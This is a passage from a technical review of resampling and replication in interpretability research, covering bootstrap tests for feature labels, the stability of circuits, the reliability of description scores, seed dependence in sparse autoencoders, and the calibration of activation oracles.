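The corrected figure is valid for a hypothesis chosen in advance, but a label is tested because it won. Shimodaira and Terada therefore divide its p-value by the chance that the label would have won if the truth lay on the boundary. In the example, dividing 0.036 by 0.382 gives 0.094, so the confidence falls from 96.4 to 90.6 percent. If the boundary is flat, the chance of winning is one half and the p-value doubles, which gives the two-sided test that Gutmann and Maymin's rule requires.

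As an example, they tested whether rabbits are closer to humans or to mice, using protein sequences of 3,414 amino acids from six mammals. Six species allow 105 possible trees. The best-scoring tree placed rabbits closer to humans, but later research with more species favors a different tree, which pairs rabbits with mice. Ordinary support for that presumably true tree was below 5 percent, low enough to reject it, but both corrected tests retained it. The 2002 method gave more than 95 percent confidence to the presumably false grouping of rabbits with humans, while the version adjusted for selection did not. Similarly, a concept that wins fewer than 5 percent of resamples may still be the best label for a feature.

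Shimodaira and Terada drew 100,000 resamples and saved time by reusing each tree's score at each amino acid instead of fitting the trees again, much as a label bootstrap reuses activations. The theory that Shimodaira summarizes in *Multistep-Multiscale Bootstrap Resampling* assumes smooth boundaries, so the line may bend near corners, where three or more concepts nearly tie. Nobody has published a test of the method on feature labels.

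### Stability selection

In regression, the discrete result is a set of selected variables. A geneticist with data on 1,000 genes from a few hundred patients might use the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to choose the genes that predict a disease. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection procedure like this on many random halves of the data, drawn without replacement, and keep the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, typically between 60 and 90 percent.

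If there are p variables and the procedure selects q of them on average from each half, the expected number of irrelevant variables that pass is at most

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 variables and a threshold of 90 percent, selecting up to 28 variables from each half keeps the expected number of false selections below one.

The proof does not require the frequency to approach a true value as the data grow. Two halves of the dataset share no observations, so they are independent, and if each selects a given irrelevant variable with probability q/p, both select it with probability (q/p)². If a variable has an overall frequency of π, both halves must select it in at least a share 2π − 1 of such splits. For an irrelevant variable, that share averages (q/p)², and Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, bounds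 the chance that it reaches 2π − 1. Adding up these bounds over the irrelevant variables gives the formula. The argument holds even at a tie, where half-samples behave like the naive bootstrap.

The formula assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing and that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. The second assumption fails for feature labels, because "wolf" is far more likely to be selected than "lamp" for a feature that responds to dogs, and rare concepts get extreme scores more often than common ones. The formula's bound therefore doesn't apply to a labeling pipeline. If it did, the bound would be 0.00125 false labels per feature for a pipeline that returns one label (q = 1) from 1,000 concepts with a 90 percent threshold.

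Shah and Samworth (2013) removed both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. For labels, an error in their sense is a label whose replication probability, on a dataset half the size, is no more than some value θ. Because the pipeline returns one label each time, the chance that any such label passes is at most

$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1}.$$

At a threshold of 90 percent, a label that would recur in at most 10 percent of half-sized datasets passes at most 12.5 percent of the time. For two exactly tied concepts, θ is 0.5 and the bound is 62.5 percent, though the actual rate is 20 percent. The guarantee is weak for near-ties, but it holds for any score and any number of synonyms if the inputs are independent and the researcher draws each half together with its complement.

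### Bootstrap and subsampling in model selection

Many regression procedures keep a variable if its effect passes a significance test. In *Subsampling Versus Bootstrapping in Resampling-Based Model Selection for Multivariable Regression*, De Bin, Janitza, Sauerbrei and Boulesteix (2016) compared the bootstrap with subsampling for such procedures. In simulated and real data, the bootstrap tended to favor larger models with more irrelevant variables.

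In a simple calculation, an irrelevant variable passes a two-sided 5 percent test in 5 percent of fresh datasets. Bootstrap resampling adds a second round of error, which raises this rate to 16.6 percent on average, while in subsamples it stays at 5 percent. Subsampling has lower power, however. A real effect of three standard errors passes in 85 percent of fresh datasets, 77 percent of bootstrap resamples and 66 percent of subsamples. These subsamples contain 63.2 percent of the data, the share of distinct observations in a bootstrap resample.

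This matters for labeling pipelines that leave a feature unlabeled unless its best score passes a threshold. With naive resamples, too many meaningless labels will pass the threshold, so subsamples are better for counting how often a feature receives any label. Subsampling loses most of this advantage when the pipeline always returns the top concept, because no fixed threshold is involved.

Ishwaran and Lu (2019) studied variable importance, a numerical result instead of a discrete one, in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Variable Importance in Random Forest Regression, Classification, and Survival*. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on its own bootstrap resample. A variable's importance is the increase in prediction error, on observations that a tree did not use, when the variable's values are scrambled.

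Bootstrapping the whole analysis distorts that measurement because it repeats observations, just as it inflates the held-out scores of written descriptions. Only about 16.4 percent of the original observations are in the resampled dataset but have no copy in a given tree's training sample, compared with 36.8 percent in the original analysis. Ishwaran and Lu compared a bootstrap restricted to those observations with subsampling. Subsampling was competitive in accuracy and much faster, and the closely related delete-d jackknife did especially well with small subsamples. For labels, this supports using subsampling to estimate the error of a held-out score, such as the rating of a written description.

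### Rivals and groups in a concept list

Support for trees differs from support for labels because biologists usually measure it for a group of species rather than a whole tree. A group's frequency is the sum over all the trees that contain it, so uncertainty elsewhere in the tree does not lower it. Around any one branch, the immediate choice is between three arrangements. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, since twenty species have more than 10²⁰ possible trees, far more than any concept list has words.

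A concept list has no such limit on close rivals. Dozens of words may score within a standard error of the winner, which makes the corner sharper and the bootstrap frequency more conservative than in Susko's three-way case. The nearest equivalent of a group of species is a group of concepts fixed before resampling, such as "canine" for "dog" and "wolf". Biologists have less need to choose their groups, because they can list every possible group before they see the data (25 for the six mammals).

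Correlation is harder to transfer from trees to concepts because it depends on which words happen to be on the list, whereas in trees it depends on rates of evolution, which biologists can model and simulate. Adding "couch" to a list that contains "sofa" can halve how often resampling selects "sofa", even if the feature and the data stay the same.

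## Resampling experiments on language models

Several experiments on language models can be used to compare resampling with other sources of variation, such as new data, new prompts and retraining. None of them counts label frequencies, but some study circuits, which, like labels, are discrete results that can change when scores nearly tie. Others rescore written descriptions or retrain the sparse autoencoder that defines the features.

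### Circuits from resampled and new datasets

A circuit is a set of a network's connections, or edges, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) tested EAP-IG, which estimates how much each edge affects the model's answer, averages the estimates over many inputs and builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. They measured the overlap between two circuits by IoU, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits.

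Méloux and colleagues rebuilt each circuit on 100 naive resamples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 for the resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges at an overlap of 0.561, and about 88 percent at 0.790. They concluded that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of data.

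The gap between resamples and new datasets is surprising. An edge's score is an average over inputs, so two resamples should differ from each other about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. Selecting the top edges need not change this. If an edge's true score lies h standard errors above the cutoff, the chance that it enters only one of two circuits from fresh datasets is

$$2\,\Phi(h)\,[1-\Phi(h)].$$

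For two resamples, h + Z replaces h, as it does for labels. The original dataset's error Z moves some edges toward the cutoff and others away from it. If the scores lie evenly around the cutoff, these effects cancel and the expected overlap is about the same as for two fresh datasets. Resamples can be less alike when many weak edges lie just below the cutoff, just as the concept with 999 close rivals won in far fewer resamples than fresh datasets. This could explain part of the gap.

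The paper's appendix suggests another cause. In the table below, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | Model | Overlap, resamples | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, resamples | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| Missing name | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
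| Missing name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 80% | 77% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 75% | 74% |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 8% | 6% |

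In the missing-name task, the model reads about two people and predicts which of them receives an object. For Llama-3.2-1B, circuit error was 66 percent on the resamples but 15 percent on the new datasets. Chance in the choice of inputs cannot explain this difference, because the standard deviation of the error across resamples was only 5 percentage points. The circuit from the original dataset had an error of 65 percent, so the resamples reproduced the original result well.

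The new datasets probably contain a different kind of prompt from the original, because Méloux and colleagues took the original dataset for this task from one earlier paper and the prompt generator from another. The paraphrased prompts gave an error of 16 percent, so they too resemble the generator's output more than the original dataset. The comparison therefore changes both the sampling method and the population of prompts at once.

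The verb agreement prompts all came from a single generator, and circuit error was nearly the same on resamples and new datasets. The gap in overlap was also smaller, with averages of 0.68 and 0.79 for the two Llama models. The later-year task, where the model must complete a date range with a year after the first one, still showed a gap in overlap even though the errors were similar.

Differences in dataset size might explain some of the remaining difference, but the paper doesn't give the sizes. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, the share of edges that two circuits don't have in common is proportional to the standard error. By that rough calculation, the new datasets would have to be about six times as large as the original to produce the whole difference between 0.561 and 0.790.

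Duplicate inputs are a less likely explanation. The paper does not discuss them, but an average counts every copy of a repeated input, as the bootstrap requires. If the software discarded the extra copies, about 63 percent of the inputs would remain and edge scores would vary only about three-quarters as much, which would increase the overlap.

Missing combinations of task and model also affect the averages. GPT-2 small has no results for the later-year task, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the average for paraphrases covers five combinations while the other two averages cover eight. Over those five combinations, the averages are 0.43 for resamples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The circuit found in GPT-2 small for verb agreement was always the same single edge. Without that case, the averages over the other seven combinations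 are 0.50 for resamples and 0.76 for new datasets.

The new datasets are the better guide to replication because each is an actual replication. Results across them are still considerably unstable in some cases. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task, for example, two circuits of equal size would share only about two-thirds of their edges.

### An overlap of 0.8 as a threshold

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap under bootstrap resampling, and tentatively suggest a threshold of 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations, GPT-2 small's one-edge circuit, reaches that threshold on naive resamples. Four reach it on new datasets.

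The same threshold is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. On the original data, the missing-name circuit for Llama-3.2-1B had seven edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of their eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75, so only an identical circuit would pass. The verb-agreement circuit for the same model had 26 edges, and a second circuit of that size could differ in two edges and still have an overlap of 0.86. The threshold also becomes easier to meet as the dataset grows, because the edge scores become more precise.

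An average overlap can also hide the existence of several different circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B on the missing-name task, the overlaps between resamples had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits were much more alike than others. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in the distribution of overlaps. They suggest that the method can produce several distinct but stable circuits for the same task.

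If two such circuits tie, the average overlap has the same weakness as label frequency. If the circuits share no edges and a fraction p of resamples returns the first, the average overlap is p² + (1 − p)². On fresh datasets p is one half, so the overlap is 0.5. With naive resampling, p varies between datasets and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as it is for two tied labels. The overlap would then exceed 0.8 in about 23 percent of datasets, and the researcher would report a stable circuit although a fresh dataset would return the other one half the time.

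A high overlap doesn't show that a circuit is accurate either. The verb-agreement circuits for Llama-3.2-1B reached an overlap of 0.80 on new datasets, but their answers differed from the full model's on 77 percent of inputs.

The threshold also doesn't test the researcher's choice of method. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the same data, changing how they scored edges, combined the scores or altered the activations. They compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit for the task. The overlap ranged from 0.07 to 1 on the missing-name task and from 0.09 to 1 on the later-year task, although six of the seven later-year circuits had almost the same error, 19 or 20 percent. A circuit could be stable across resamples and still change almost completely if the researcher took the median edge score over inputs instead of the sum.

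### Stability at 1,000 inputs

The scoring method may add to the instability. Méloux and colleagues compared EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG refines, with exact measurements of the effect of removing an edge in GPT-2 small. Relative to their means, the EAP scores varied more from input to input than the exact effects did. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tried to reduce such variation with a different scoring rule, CEAP, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

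Both EAP-IG and CEAP start from pairs of prompts, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They move the model's input from one prompt to the other in K small steps. At step k, let aᵏ be an activation on an edge and gᵏ the gradient, which is how strongly the model's answer responds to a small change in that activation. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

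EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moved during that step. This matters when an activation moves a long way without affecting the answer at that point. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which one branch of a function changes the output by 0.67 and another by 1. The rule behind EAP-IG scores them 1.11 and 1, so the weaker branch ranks first. (The published calculation gives three times these values because it omits a factor of one third, but the order is the same.) CEAP's rule scores them 0.67 and 1.

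Wu and colleagues tested both methods on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, using the same three kinds of task. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from a pool of about 10,000. They built a circuit from each subset, measured the overlap in all six pairs of circuits, and repeated this for many circuit sizes.

These overlaps describe the stability of circuits built from 1,000 inputs. Two subsets drawn separately would share only about 100 prompts on average, so they are almost like fresh datasets of that size. Circuits built from all 10,000 prompts should be more stable, since their edge scores have standard errors about 3.2 times smaller. By the earlier rough calculation, an overlap of 0.80 at 1,000 inputs would rise to about 0.93 at 10,000. The design avoids the duplicates of a naive bootstrap, but four subsets give only a coarse estimate, and the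 six pairs are not independent because each circuit appears in three of them.

CEAP's overlap was higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues show the results as curves and give no average improvement. They also checked that the method was not returning the same irrelevant circuit every time. CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as EAP-IG's, though not consistently better. The new rule therefore seems to improve reproducibility more than accuracy.

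Their other main finding is that GPT-2 small's circuits for verb agreement vary with the prompt template, the fixed sentence pattern that a generator fills with different words. When they built a separate circuit for each prompt, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. In one case, they applied the circuit from a sentence about senators to a sentence about teachers. The full model gave a plural verb a probability 0.12 higher than a singular verb, but with the senators circuit, the singular verb's probability was 0.22 higher.

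This does not necessarily conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They averaged edge scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates if each dataset contains a similar mixture. They also had no paraphrases for verb agreement, the task in which Wu and colleagues found the two groups. Resampling a dataset roughly preserves its mixture of templates and cannot add a template that the dataset lacks. A bootstrap can therefore show a stable circuit that applies to only some wordings of the task.

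### Scores for written descriptions

For written descriptions, van der Ben and colleagues compared several sources of variation in one set of experiments. They studied sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- **Corpus:** the passages came from a general text collection called the Pile, from another web collection called C4, from Wikipedia or from computer code.
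- **Draw:** for each feature, five separate draws took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Wording:** Gemini Flash wrote three paraphrases of each description.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high when the passages that express the described concept are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

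Their reliability coefficient is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
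| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation or detection score, but using different passages changed both greatly. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. A low coefficient for corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

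On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over about 240 features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. If the passages for each feature had varied independently, these averages would have differed by only a few hundredths, so something must have affected many features at once, perhaps the passages used for scoring. Such shared shifts lower the published reliability coefficient. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing them would raise the coefficient from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still very low.

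Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributes to the variance. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, their text attributes 59 percent to the draw of passages, but their detailed results give 50 percent, with an interval from 46 to 54. The detailed percentages for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and autoencoder design add up to about 100, so they don't include differences between features. Both figures are therefore best read as shares of the variation from those five sources, not of all variation in the scores. Autoencoder design accounted for only 2 percent, so an apparent difference between two designs could easily come from the use of different passages.

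These differences matter to a researcher who picks the best-scoring features for further study. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random lists would, or less. With 239 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average. Rewording the descriptions changed the top ten much less. For simulation and detection on Apertus-8B, about nine of the ten features stayed the same.

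A label can be stable even when its score is not. One feature received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 each time. Descriptions from different draws were generally similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space. Interpreting that average requires knowing how similar the descriptions of unrelated features are. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about scores but little about how often resampling would produce the same label.

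A naive bootstrap of the corpus would also show less variation than these draws, because naive resamples share their top passages far more often. Each of the 100 strongest passages has a 1 percent chance of appearing in both of two draws. But the draws all use the same 100 passages, so they may still vary less than passages from a new corpus would.

### Features that change with the training seed

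All of the resampling so far treats the feature as fixed. But retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data can change its features if the researcher uses a different random seed, which sets choices such as the starting weights. The researcher then has to decide which new feature corresponds to the old one before checking whether it gets the same label.

A common method compares the directions that represent the features in the network's activity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if some feature in the other autoencoder has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7. That threshold is far above the similarity of two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it allows paired directions to be more than 45 degrees apart, so paired features can respond to noticeably different inputs. The paper also uses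 a stricter test that compares both the directions an autoencoder uses to detect features and those it uses to reconstruct activity.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and averaged the similarity of the pairs. The average was about 0.80 on language-model activity with TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. Features that were more similar across autoencoders also tended to have more similar automatically written descriptions. Many features could still lack a good match even with an average of 0.80.

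In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure each feature's stability by estimating the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

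However, the unstable features tended to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space across training runs, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not simply noise. Suppose one autoencoder has two perpendicular features, one for football and one for rankings. A second autoencoder could cover the same plane with two directions rotated by 45 degrees, one of which responds to both football and rankings. Each new direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with an old one, just passing the 0.7 cutoff, but the label could still change from "football" to "league tables". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a synthetic model in which autoencoders recover the shared region but not the original individual features.

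*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features from different seeds have similar effects on the output of DINOv2, an image model. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Even when the effects are similar, it remains open whether a feature would keep its label in the other autoencoder, and the paper suggests that answering this would require more detailed annotations of object parts and textures.

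Seed dependence matters more for some claims than for others. Engineers who use one autoencoder to monitor a model need to know what that autoencoder's features respond to, so other training runs are irrelevant. A claim that the model itself represents a concept is more convincing when independently trained autoencoders recover the concept. Neuron labels avoid this problem as long as the network stays the same.

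### Variation that resampling the inputs cannot show

A bootstrap of the probing inputs estimates the effect of choosing other inputs from the same source. It does not estimate the effect of using another corpus, an unseen prompt template, a different explainer or scoring rule, or a newly trained autoencoder. If the explainer samples its answers, repeating the labeling can also produce different descriptions from the same passages, and this variation comes from the explainer rather than the data.

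More data can make the omission harder to notice. Suppose two labels compete and the true lead of one over the other varies between corpora with a standard deviation of τ. If σ/√n is the standard error within a corpus, the observed lead varies across corpora with a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tau^2.$$

The bootstrap estimates only the first term. Enlarging the dataset shrinks that term and leaves τ² unchanged.

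In a hypothetical example, a label leads by three standard errors on 10,000 inputs from one corpus, and τ, the standard deviation of the true lead across corpora, is twice the standard error. The label wins in 99.9 percent of naive resamples. If errors are normal and every average lead across corpora was equally plausible beforehand, it has an 83 percent chance of winning on a dataset of the same size from a new corpus. With a million inputs from each corpus and the same observed lead, the label would win in practically all naive resamples, but its chance of winning on the new corpus would rise only to 86 percent.

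To estimate τ, the researcher has to label the feature on several corpora. Estimating the effects of the explainer and the training seed likewise requires several of each. Two or three can reveal a large effect but cannot measure it precisely. When a probing dataset is already large, a few thousand inputs from another source will probably be more informative than more resamples of the original dataset.

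## Whether agreement between labels tracks correctness

A label can recur in every resample, on every corpus and with every explainer, and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. The most detailed study of this kind concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle describes the activity on one prompt instead of labeling a feature, but researchers can similarly test whether recurring answers are more likely to be correct.

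### Agreement in a secret-word game

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses a game that also appears in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*. Each of 20 copies of a model learns to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "salt", without saying it. The oracle receives the copy's activations on a prompt like "Hint me" and has to name the word. The word is not in the prompt, so a better-than-chance result has to come from the activations. Grading requires no human judgment. Twenty words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles.

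Torrielli and colleagues call one of their five confidence measures a "bootstrap", but it resamples no data. They run the oracle twenty times on the same question and activations, with some randomness in its text generation, and measure confidence as the share of answers that give the most common word. This is like rerunning an explainer on the same passages, whereas label frequency comes from changing the inputs.

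They judged each measure mainly by its calibration error and its AUROC. For the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. If every answer had 90 percent agreement and 60 percent were correct, the error would be 0.30. A low error is not enough, because a method could achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy. AUROC measures whether confidence separates right from wrong answers. Here it is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one.

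A setting called temperature controls how random the oracle's answers are. The table shows how temperature affects the twenty-answer method, and compares that method with scoring a known list of the 20 words.

| Oracle | Error at temperature 0.3 | Error at 1.0 | Lowest error (temperature) | AUROC at 1.0 | AUROC, scoring the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.334 | 0.057 | 0.057 (1.0) | 0.829 | 0.940 |
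| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.479 | 0.147 | 0.077 (2.0) | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.613 | 0.177 | 0.040 (1.75) | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.453 | 0.134 | 0.117 (1.3) | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The error dropped sharply between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0 because the added randomness brought agreement down toward accuracy. At 0.3 the oracle mostly repeated itself, whether it was right or wrong. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell slightly over the same range, from 41.9 percent to 40.2 percent. An agreement of 90 percent therefore means little unless the temperature is known, just as a label frequency means little without the size of the resample.

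Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement on a few labeled words equals the accuracy on those words. Five words were enough to bring the error on the remaining words close to the lowest achievable. On Gemma-3-27B, however, the error fell only from 0.135 at the default temperature of 1.0 to 0.124. Tuning for calibration can also make the answers worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 roughly halved the calibration error, but accuracy fell from 22.5 to 17.2 percent and AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770. A researcher who only wants to know which answers to check first would do better with a lower temperature.

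High agreement worked well as a filter in the same game. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested an oracle that was right 46.6 percent of the time. Of the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were right. But the filter kept only 19.4 percent of the items, so it discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers. A strict threshold on label frequency similarly discards many correct labels.

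### Choosing from a list

Scoring the known list separated right from wrong answers best on all four oracles. This method computes the probability that the oracle would answer with each of the 20 words, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and picks the most probable word. Its accuracy was 53 to 65 percent, compared with 22 to 43 percent for the twenty-answer method at a temperature of 1.0. On every oracle, at least 90 percent of the answers in the more confident half were correct.

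Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words on the list. For example, the oracle wrote "secret" or "password", often copying a word from its own question. In 44 to 64 percent of samples, none of the twenty answers was the secret word, so they would have been wrong even if they had all agreed. Scoring the words on the list still identified the right one in about a quarter of those samples. The list made the task much easier than labeling a hidden feature, because it always included the right answer and contained no synonyms.

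When the oracle was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings did not usefully predict whether it was correct. AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and for the Gemma-2-9B oracle the rating was 100 almost every time.

The 6,000 samples are also weaker evidence than 6,000 independent samples would be, because each secret word was used for 300 of them. With the twenty-answer method at a temperature of 1.0, Qwen3-8B found "moon" 83 percent of the time and "rock" 12 percent. Based on its accuracies on the 20 words, the standard error of its overall accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all samples were independent. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also resampled whole words, and the main comparisons between methods had the same result in almost every resample.

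Calibration did not always carry over to new words. In one test, a standard correction, a logistic regression fitted to ten words, was applied to the other ten. It cut the error of the twenty-answer method from 0.145 to 0.012 on Qwen3.6-27B but raised it from 0.061 to 0.094 on Qwen3-8B. Calibrating label frequency on features with known meanings could likewise increase the error on features with unknown meanings.

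### Feature labels with known answers

No published study appears to have tested whether labels that recur more often are more likely to be correct. Yan and colleagues measured how often labels recur, but the correct labels for their features weren't known. Several other groups measured correctness without counting how often each label recurred.

Bykov and colleagues counted how often a labeling method named the right class of an output neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used neurons with known concepts to compare similarity scores. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. Their summary measure is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU reached 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and accuracy 0.72.

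IoU therefore beat AUROC here, although Network Dissection, which uses IoU, did far worse than the AUROC method in the tests by Bykov and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Network Dissection applies a fixed activation cutoff to individual pixels, while Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the cutoff on a separate 5 percent of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also pool all the neurons in their measure, which penalizes a score that ranks concepts correctly for each neuron but is higher for some neurons than for others. Such differences between neurons would not affect a pipeline that labels one neuron at a time.

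Their checks with damaged concept data show which kind of wrong label each score can miss. Deleting examples makes a concept too narrow, and adding about as many false examples as there are real ones makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases, and the table gives the percentage of neurons for which it did, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Score | Fell when examples were missing | Fell with false examples added |
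|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Share of active inputs that contain the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Yan and colleagues call the third-row score precision and the fourth-row score recall, while Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names. The third-row score cannot detect a label that is too broad, and the fourth-row score often misses one that is too narrow, because deleting examples at random leaves the share it measures unchanged on average.

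### Testing a label on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test the labels of hidden neurons on newly generated images. They cluster the images that activate a neuron most strongly, use CLIP to propose concepts for each cluster, and have an image generator draw pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the original dataset did. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the pipeline proposed both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", but the activation rate was 98 percent for pictures of the coat and only 26 percent for pictures of the beards. If the two traits usually occur together in the original images, resampling those images can't show which one activates the neuron.

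On hidden neurons in ResNet-50, labels from the full method had an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference is automatic, because Ji and colleagues discard concepts with below-average rates and then average only the rest. The output neurons provide a fairer test because their class names are known. On one measure of similarity between label and class name, adding the verification step raised the average from 0.419 to 0.455, compared with 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect, which has no such step.

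Testing a neuron on generated pictures can expose a label that reflects a coincidence in the dataset. In Yan and colleagues' hospital example, synthetic X-rays of lung opacity would probably lack the hospital's markings, so a neuron that responds to the markings should stay inactive. But the test would miss a label that is too narrow. If a neuron for pets were labeled "dog", generated pictures of dogs would strongly activate it, and the label would get a high activation rate. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this as a general limit of tests based on generated inputs.

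The pictures also have to resemble the network's training data. For a network trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views, and the average activation rate was 75 percent, compared with 84 percent for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply a related check to sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They match features to human-annotated concepts, allowing several features to share one concept, and test the matches by changing specific attributes. The matches sometimes held up less well when the autoencoder had more features.

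### How more data can stabilize a wrong label

Resampling and extra data help with random error, but not with a systematic error, which favors the same wrong concept every time. Suppose that of the images that activate a neuron for pets, 96 percent show pets, 3 percent show other animals and 1 percent show no animal. If the score is the share of activating images that contain the concept, "animal" has a true score of 0.99 and the correct label, "pet", has 0.96.

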